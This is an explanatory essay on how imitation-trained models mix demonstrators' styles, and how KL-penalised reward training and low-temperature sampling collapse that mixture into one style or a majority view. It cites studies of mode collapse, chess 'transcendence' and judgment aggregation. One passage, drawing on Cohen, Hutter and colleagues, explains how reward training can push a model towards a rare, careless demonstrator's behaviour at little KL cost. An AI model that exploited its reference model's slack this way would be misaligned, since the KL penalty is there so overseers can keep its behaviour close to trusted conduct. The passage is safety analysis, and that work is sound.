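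Jia and colleagues criticised the standard benchmarks in 2024 for containing little variety. Most Meta-World tasks have one solution, and Push-T has at most two. Robomimic, the collection that includes Tool-Hang and Transport, has demonstrations from people of varying skill, but its designers didn't choose tasks with several solutions. The tasks Jia and colleagues designed have between 2 and 24 solutions, with about the same number of demonstrations for each.

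Blending is therefore a real danger where demonstrators conflict, as in the tissue task, but popular benchmarks rarely test for it. A high score on them is weak evidence that a policy can handle disagreement, and equal scores don't show that two policies would handle it equally well. It is still unclear how common such conflicts are outside these benchmarks. Pan and colleagues don't establish how much disagreement arises when one policy learns many tasks, and Datres and colleagues haven't yet measured it in large real-robot datasets.

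## What reward training does to a learned mixture of styles

Developers usually follow imitation with *reward training* before putting a language model into use. The model writes answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the *reference model*, a copy of the imitator from before reward training began. After reward training, a model that had learned to mix its demonstrators at the right rates may no longer do so.

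Write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the probability under the model in training, and R(y) for the answer's reward. Training maximises

E_π( R(y) ) − β × KL

where E_π is the average over the model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. Most developers use a reverse penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), but some use a forward one, KL(π_ref‖π). Going by the usual labels, a reverse penalty should leave one style and a forward penalty should keep them all.

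### The best model under each penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the labels are a poor guide here. They ask which model each objective would favour if training worked perfectly. With a reverse penalty, the objective rearranges to

β log Z − β KL(π‖G), where G(y) = π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes G add up to one. Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π = G. The optimum is therefore

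reverse penalty: π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β )

With a forward penalty, the part of the objective that depends on π is the average reward plus β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this, so its derivative has the same value, λ, for every answer:

R(y) + β π_ref(y) / π(y) = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

forward penalty: π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( λ − R(y) )

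Here λ is larger than the highest reward, and only one value of it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model recommends car-free streets in half its answers and leaves the decision to the reader in the other half, and recommending earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.05, the reverse penalty multiplies the odds of a recommendation by e², or 7.4, which raises its share of answers to 88%. With the forward penalty and rewards of 0.1 and 0, the normalizing constant λ is 0.131, and the share rises to 0.025/0.031, or 81%.

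| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88 / 12 | 81 / 19 |
| 0.01 | 99.995 / 0.005 | 95 / 5 |
| 0.001 | 100 / 0, to any practical precision | 99.5 / 0.5 |

Neither penalty preserves the mixture. As β falls, the minority style's share shrinks exponentially under the reverse penalty and roughly in proportion to β under the forward one. Starting from an even split, one style reaches a 99% share when the reward gap is 4.6 times β under the reverse penalty and 49.5 times β under the forward one. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value of β.

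*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same reverse-KL formula, arguing that the penalty prevents collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities do stay above zero, but in the second row of the table only one conversation in about 22,000 leaves the decision to the reader.

Gaps of this size arise easily when the reward comes from people's judgements. The standard reward model sets the difference between two rewards to the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If only 55% of raters prefer the recommendation, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At β = 0.05, that gap turns an even split into 98/2 under the reverse penalty and 89/11 under the forward one.

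### When both styles earn the same reward

If two styles earn equal rewards, each formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, so a 70/30 split stays at 70/30 under either penalty, at any β. Equal rewards are usual in mathematics, where a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. *SAGE* (2026) argues that reverse-KL training neglects rare correct answers, and at the optimum they do stay rare relative to common correct ones.

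GX-Chen and colleagues also count an unchanged ratio as a failure if it is lopsided, although it is a success for someone who wants to preserve the demonstrators' proportions. They call an optimum multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. So if the reference model splits two correct answers 99/1, the optimum is concentrated, even though reward training hasn't changed the ratio. By that standard, they write in the 2026 version of their abstract, the optimum under either KL penalty tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region in common settings.

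The mixture is also fragile. Under the reverse penalty at β = 0.05, a bonus of only 0.042 shifts a 70/30 mixture to 50/50 if given to the minority style, or to 84/16 if given to the majority. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of trade-off in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicted a switch in preference at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

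### A forward penalty is not forward KL to a target

Training with a reverse penalty minimises reverse KL to the target G. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward penalty does not minimise forward KL to any target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. If they assume that such a target exists and solve for it, the solution contains π, so the target would move as the model trained.

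Minimizing forward KL to G would mean maximum likelihood training on samples from G. Developers approximate this when they fine-tune on only a model's high-scoring answers. A forward KL penalty instead amounts to maximum likelihood training on the reference model's answers, good and bad, while the reward term still averages over the new model's answers.

The choice of penalty affects how often the trained model blends styles. Suppose the reference model uses each of two styles 49.95% of the time and a muddled blend 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores the blend 0.1 higher than either style. At β = 0.05, the optimal model blends in 0.7% of answers under the reverse penalty and in 50% under the forward one. Turning half the answers into blends raises the average reward by 0.05. The reverse penalty for this change is 0.14, because the reference model rarely blends. The forward penalty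 is only 0.03, because it depends mainly on how much probability the two original styles lose and hardly at all on where that probability goes. At β = 0.01, most answers are blends under both penalties.

### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward so that the optimum covers every good answer. Their method, MARA, picks one good answer z with a high reference probability as an anchor. Every answer y whose reward passes a threshold then gets the new reward

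R(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The second term exactly offsets y being rarer than z in the reference model, so with a reverse KL penalty all the good answers end up equally probable. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

The first test of MARA used a language model with 3 billion parameters, which had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training with a KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single number, whatever the value of β. Most of these runs settled on 1, which already had the higher probability under the reference model. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers at nearly equal rates.

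The optimum doesn't fully explain the collapse in this experiment. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal model would have kept the reference model's ratio between them. Any run that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum, which suggests that the training process also removed variety.

The next test used a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model and a reward model that scored the chat model's answers to open-ended requests. GRPO and RLOO are standard reward-training algorithms. The scores in the second column come from a different reward model on new prompts, and the last column shows the number of distinct kinds of answer in ten attempts.

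| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

Ordinary reward training hardly reduced the number of kinds here, so there was little collapse for MARA to repair. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain is probably real. A measure of how far the answers differed in meaning fell under every method, from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193. In a drug-design test, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the baseline within a fixed budget. However, two of the four gains weren't statistically significant, and the molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

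### The evidence that direction matters

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *The Choice of Divergence*. They report that training with reverse KL left their model with one style of solution, while training with forward KL kept several. They attribute the loss of styles to reverse KL being mode-seeking.

Li and colleagues use forward KL in an unusual way, however. Before training, the model attempts each question eight times, and the questions it nearly always gets right go into a separate set. The model trains on the rest using reward alone, with no penalty. On the separate set, it gets no reward and trains only to keep giving its earlier correct answers, using either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. They call this rehearsal.

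They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, then tested it on similar queries (Bird), a different collection of databases (Spider) and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, either with its first choice or in at least one of several attempts (8 to 64 for mathematics).

| Training | Bird, first choice | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
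|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on the training task, but forward KL was clearly better on Spider and mathematics. The table is therefore stronger evidence that rehearsal prevents forgetting than that it preserves several styles of answer to one question. The rehearsal loss in the main experiments also used only one stored answer, and therefore only one style, for each mastered question.

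Increasing the weight of the Jensen–Shannon rehearsal term from 0.01 to 0.2 also raised success within 16 attempts on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%. When Li and colleagues applied both reward and rehearsal to every question, success within 16 attempts reached 76.6%, above the untrained model, but first-choice accuracy fell to 57.4%.

These results are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas. On a question that Li and colleagues' model has mastered, no reward competes with the forward KL term, so the optimum is the distribution of the stored answers. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a forward penalty that competes with a reward on the same question. Rehearsal also keeps training the model on every stored answer, as behavioural cloning does, whereas a reverse penalty is estimated from the model's current answers.

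The effect of forward KL also depends on which distribution it is measured against. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), fine-tuning with forward KL takes probability away from old behaviour, while reward training with reverse KL can leave that behaviour intact. The forward KL there is measured against new data that lack the old behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues' method measures it against the old model's own answers.

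### Why styles disappear even when all correct answers earn the same

In theory, giving a reward of 1 for every correct answer should preserve the proportions of correct styles, but many researchers report that it doesn't. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among all the correct answers. Adding a reverse KL penalty and letting its weight β approach zero singles out one ideal model, which drops the wrong answers and keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct ones, but a real model may be unable to represent that ideal.

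Dymetman's example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol can't take the first into account. It can still guarantee a correct sequence by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2, the best model that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. In both cases, the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single symbol got almost no probability, though they have about 49% in the ideal distribution.

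Dymetman recommends minimising forward KL to the ideal instead, which can bring the same restricted model much closer to that ideal. But this version is correct only about 39% of the time, barely above the reference model's 35%. It covers the correct sequences by also producing many incorrect ones, a trade-off few people would accept in a mathematics assistant.

Dymetman also tested a model that could represent the ideal exactly, using exact gradients with no sampling noise. It still collapsed when β was small, because the steep early gain in correctness pulled it towards a single answer. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably. The same kind of collapse may have occurred in the task with the numbers 1 and 2, although those runs also had sampling noise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise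 attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting that pressure.

So far, each reward has belonged to a single answer, but a style is a large group of answers, some right and some wrong. Suppose two styles of proof start at 50/50, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. A model that can adjust every answer separately will remove the wrong answers from both styles, so as β approaches zero, the split approaches 45 to 40, or about 53/47. If the model can only make a whole style more or less common, each style's reward is in effect its accuracy. The rewards then differ by 0.1, and at β = 0.01 a reverse penalty gives 99.995/0.005, as in the first example. The checker and the penalty are the same in both cases, so the results differ because of how finely the model can adjust its answers.

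Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give evidence that real models behave partly like the second case. They define a *strategy* as a group of answers whose probabilities rise and fall together in training. On a set of mathematics problems, the probabilities of two answers were much more strongly linked when the answers used the same method. They also prove that if one strategy's reward exceeds the next best by a large enough multiple of β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that strategy, under either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty.

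In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose at first and then often dropped abruptly, even with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% with GRPO alone, 43.3% with a KL penalty and 40.0% with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Li and colleagues had recommended Jensen–Shannon as their best option, so its benefit may depend on the rehearsal set-up or the task. Huang and colleagues' own method reached 56.7%, but accuracy doesn't measure how many strategies the model kept.

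### Keeping the demonstrators' proportions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and coding problems, where it rarely matters which correct method the model prefers. When people disagree about values, how often the model expresses each view may matter, and a method that restores variety can still get those proportions wrong.

MARA, for example, makes every individual answer above the threshold equally probable, so a style with more possible wordings gets a larger share. If 70% of the reference model's answers recommend car-free streets and 30% leave the decision to the reader, MARA doesn't aim to preserve that split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. Without a KL penalty, rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 would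 give a 60/40 split whatever the demonstrators did.

Huang and colleagues' method comes closer to preserving the original shares. A language model first lists four strategies for each question, and training then penalises any strategy that grows faster than the others relative to the reference model. The penalty is zero when all the strategies grow by the same factor, which would keep a 70/30 split at 70/30. Simply prompting the model with the list brought little or no benefit, so the benefit appears to come from the balancing. To use this method when people disagree, someone would have to list their views in advance.

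*MaD-RL* (2026) rewards the model for matching a chosen distribution of answers. It counts how often the model gives each kind of answer and compares the counts with the target, using forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. A developer could set the target to 70/30 directly, but only after deciding which answers belong to which view and whose proportions to use. When the target is the reward-weighted distribution G, target counts are usually unavailable because sampling from G is intractable. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore approximates forward KL within small groups of the model's own answers. This can protect a style that still appears in those groups but can't recover one that has stopped appearing.

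### When the reference model hedges

The methods above are meant to preserve the variety in a reference model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a safety objection to relying on a varied reference model. A KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust, but the reference model only predicts what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor gives some probability to many behaviours, including some that those people would never choose. Reward training can then pick out one of these behaviours while incurring only a small KL penalty.

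Under the −ln w rule, the penalty for switching to one demonstrator's style can be small. Suppose 1% of the reference model's probability comes from imitating a careless demonstrator. A model that copies this person completely has a reverse KL of at most 4.6 nats over a run of any length. At β = 0.05 the penalty is at most 0.23, so the switch improves the training objective if it adds more than 0.23 to the run's total reward. A forward KL penalty isn't reliably safer, as the muddled-blend example showed.

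Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference model, like the imitator that takes an action only to the extent that its plausible models of the demonstrator agree on it, and otherwise asks for help. This would limit what reward training can exploit, but it would also remove much of the mixture that advocates of covering want to keep. The reference model's probabilities look the same whether it is unsure what one person would do or has correctly learned that people differ. The more faithfully an imitator covers rare demonstrators, the smaller the KL penalty when reward training turns it into one of them.

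## How sampling turns a mixture into a majority

A model that has learned its demonstrators' exact proportions, and has never gone through reward training, can still give every user the majority's answer. This happens because developers rarely sample from the distribution q that the model learned. They usually sharpen it first with a setting called the *temperature*, T. Before choosing each token, the sampler replaces the model's probabilities with

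q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y q(y)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, common tokens gain probability and rare ones lose it. As T approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is known as *greedy choice*.

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 2.25, which is a 69/31 split, and at 0.2 they become 7.6, or 88/12. Small minorities lose the most. A view that the model gives 1% of the time appears in about one answer in 9,800 at a temperature of 0.5. Reward training also sharpens a mixture, but it favours whatever scores well, while a low temperature favours whatever is already common. The effect of temperature is also easier to undo, since setting it back to 1 restores the original mixture.

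Sharpening helps an imitator that covers its demonstrators' actions but also gives a little probability to invalid ones. Suppose a car goes left 49.5% of the time, goes right 49.5% of the time and takes an invalid action 1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, left and right stay equally likely and the probability of an invalid action falls to 0.02%. Over a hundred such steps, the chance of at least one invalid action drops from the 63% given earlier to 2%.

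Lowering the temperature can't help an imitator that has already blended, though. When half the drivers pass three metres to the left of the obstacle and half pass three metres to the right, the single bell curve that minimises forward KL is centred on the obstacle, and the imitator hits it in 25% of runs. At a temperature of 0.1 the curve is narrower but has the same centre, so the imitator hits the obstacle in 68% of runs.

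### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used low-temperature sampling to make imitators better than anyone they imitated. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on records of human chess games from Lichess, keeping only games between players rated below a maximum of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The average Lichess rating is about 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a game record, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then measured each model's strength over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different levels.

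At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed its teachers. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that their inspiration was Maia 1, an earlier model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 that plays at about 1500.

The proof first shows that if every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, so it can't outscore the best demonstrator. Greedy choice can outscore the best demonstrator because it keeps only the most common move. Zhang and colleagues show that when it does, sampling at any temperature below some positive threshold does too.

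Suppose one weak player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder X, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder Y. The pooled data contain the best move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time. An imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 does no better than either player. At 0.2 it finds the best move 68% of the time, and with greedy choice it always does. It improves on the players, even though each is wrong more often than right, because their mistakes differ. If both players made blunder X instead, the pooled data would contain that blunder 60% of the time, and an imitator using greedy choice would always make it, doing worse than either player.

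The chess results fit this explanation reasonably well. In positions from the weakest model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. We'd expect this if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%, so it was still far from strong. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

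"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" attributes the third model's failure to outperform the players it learned from to a lack of variety in its data. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1000 varied most, and those of players rated up to 1500 varied least. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, whereas 1500-rated players share more of their weaknesses. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, all of which ended up rated about 1500. The limit could also come from the size of the network or from having to work out the position from the list of moves.

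### What the vote counts

Greedy choice picks the move with the highest total probability across players, which may not be the move most players prefer, although it is often described as a majority vote. Suppose two players choose move A 55% of the time and move B 45%, and a third always chooses B. Two of the three prefer A, but B makes up 63% of the pooled data, so greedy choice picks B. Sekhari and colleagues treat adding probabilities and counting preferences as separate ways to combine experts, along with another that counts only the experts who have a clear preference.

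The model also can't count how many players chose each move in most chess positions, because nearly every game is unique after about the fifteenth move. It has to generalise from similar positions. Greedy choice makes this harder, because the imitator soon reaches positions that few of its demonstrators ever saw. If players make the most popular move 70% of the time, a run of 40 such moves occurs about once in 1.6 million games. Sekhari and colleagues prove that in the worst case, which chess evidently isn't, the number of demonstrations needed to learn a noisy expert's preferred actions from recordings alone grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert's preference is clear at every step.

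Abreu, Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). Each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had the rest wrong, with errors chosen independently. A small language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

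Real misconceptions are often shared, and Abreu and colleagues accept that a vote may not remove them. Their alternative is for people to write mostly about what they know. In another simulation, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. This simulation drops the assumption that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question, and without it an imitator can beat its teachers at any temperature. For example, if a lawyer writes only about law and a doctor only about medicine, a model that copies both faithfully can answer more questions correctly than either.

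### When the likeliest answer belongs to the minority

In text, the most probable answer may not come from the larger group. Suppose 60% of writers answer in style A, using three equally common wordings, and the other 40% answer in style B, all with the same wording. Each version of A has a probability of 20%, compared with 40% for B. If the four wordings all begin with different words, greedy decoding picks B.

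The result changes if the three versions of A start with the same words and differ only later. At the first word that separates the styles, A then has 60% of the probability and B has 40%, so greedy decoding picks A. The table shows the share of answers in style A.

| Temperature | A's wordings differ from the first word | A's wordings share an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 69% |
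| 0.2 | 9% | 88% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

The writers and their views are the same in both columns, so which group the model copies depends on phrasing. A group that uses a stock phrase, such as a standard refusal, has an advantage over a larger group whose members each write in their own words.

Sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens wouldn't help. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that the two methods aren't equivalent. Sharpening whole answers favours an opening with one very likely continuation over an opening with many less likely ones. They want this for mathematics, where many unlikely continuations may be a sign that the model has taken a wrong turn. For the two styles, sharpening whole answers produces the results in the middle column of the table wherever the wordings diverge.

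A greedy sampler and an imitator trained on reverse KL can commit to different groups. If the imitator can represent either style but not both, copying A gives a reverse KL of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and copying B gives −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Reverse KL therefore favours A however many wordings A's writers use, while the greedy sampler picks B because B is still the most likely single answer.

To find the larger group, a developer has to add up the probability of every answer in each group. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the majority answer this way but notes that the exact sum is intractable, so the practical method is to sample many answers and count them. In the example, style A gets the majority in about 85% of samples of 25 answers drawn at a temperature of 1. Counting is easy when the answers are numbers, but with essays someone has to decide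 which ones express the same view.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even a perfect count on every question can produce a set of answers that makes no sense. Three demonstrators answer questions about two claims, p and q, and about whether both are true:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstrator | yes | yes | yes |
| Second demonstrator | yes | no | no |
| Third demonstrator | no | yes | no |
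| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each demonstrator is consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority denies that both hold. An imitator that uses greedy choice gives these same answers when asked the three questions in separate conversations. Committing on each question therefore produces a contradiction here, whereas with the three proposals discussed earlier it produced a platform that no writer held.

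This table comes from the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how groups combine their members' judgments. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the problem the *discursive dilemma*. It grew out of a legal puzzle in which three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. One majority finds that the contract was valid, and another finds that the defendant's behaviour breached it. Only one judge believes both, so a majority finds the defendant not liable.

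List and Pettit prove that the fault isn't peculiar to majority voting. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of judgments, as long as each person's own set is complete and logically consistent.
- It gives everyone's judgments equal weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, so that the group's judgment on each depends only, and in the same way, on people's judgments about that proposition.
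- Its results are always complete and consistent, and include whatever follows logically from them.

Groups can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can vote on p and q and derive the rest, or adopt one person's judgments entirely. They can also accept only what everyone agrees on, which leaves some questions open, much as Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator asks for help when its candidates disagree. The problem doesn't arise if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. Opinions that run from cautious to bold may often have this structure.

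An imitator that fits its data well avoids the contradiction within a single transcript because it conditions on its earlier answers, giving more weight to demonstrators who would have answered the same way. After a yes to p, only the first two demonstrators remain possible. If the imitator then says yes to q, only the first remains, who also says yes to "p and q". If it says no to q, only the second remains, who says no to "p and q". At a temperature of 1, this amounts to picking a demonstrator at random and giving that person's full set of answers. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns rules that always give the same result for the same judgments. The imitator needs training data in which the same person answers several related questions, or some other way to learn which answers go together.

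With greedy choice, the transcript is still consistent, but its conclusion can depend on which question comes first. Suppose the first demonstrator supplied 40% of the data and the other two 30% each, which leaves all three majorities unchanged. If the user asks about p first, the model answers yes, then yes to q by 40 to 30, and then yes to "p and q". If the user asks about "p and q" first, the model answers no by 60 to 40, and its later answers have to be consistent with that. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* proves that when a group's earlier decisions constrain its later ones, this dependence on order is sometimes unavoidable and lets whoever sets the agenda influence the result. Here the user sets the agenda by choosing the order of the questions. Sampling at a temperature of 1 removes the effect, because each demonstrator's set of answers then appears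 in proportion to that demonstrator's share of the data, whatever the order.

### When a majority is worth following

The case for following a majority is strongest when a question has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this argument to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty source, the majority is right no more often than any one of them.

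A low temperature isn't always best, even for questions of fact. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a model solves different hard problems at different temperatures, so a developer who can check many attempts benefits from varying the temperature. But *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that most applications use a single temperature for everything. If a developer picks that temperature to make arithmetic more accurate, it also applies to questions about what a city should do.

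The argument from errors fails for those questions because the minority view isn't a mistake. If the writers on car-free streets are split 70/30, as before, sampling at a temperature of 0.2 cuts the minority's share to 1.4%. Greedy decoding removes it entirely, although the model's underlying probabilities are still 70% and 30%.

Majority rule can also be defended when there is no right answer. As List notes in *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, May's theorem shows that it is the only decision rule with four appealing procedural properties. That is a good reason for a city council to vote on street policy, since the city can have only one, but a much weaker reason for a language model to give thousands of separate readers the same recommendation.

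If the training data record who wrote what, a developer can remove errors without removing the disagreement. The system draws a writer's label at random for each conversation, then samples at a low temperature from the model's imitation of that writer. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low temperature improves on even a single demonstrator whose errors are random, so each writer's random errors should mostly disappear while the 70/30 split between the writers stays. Anything a writer does consistently would also stay, including mistakes.
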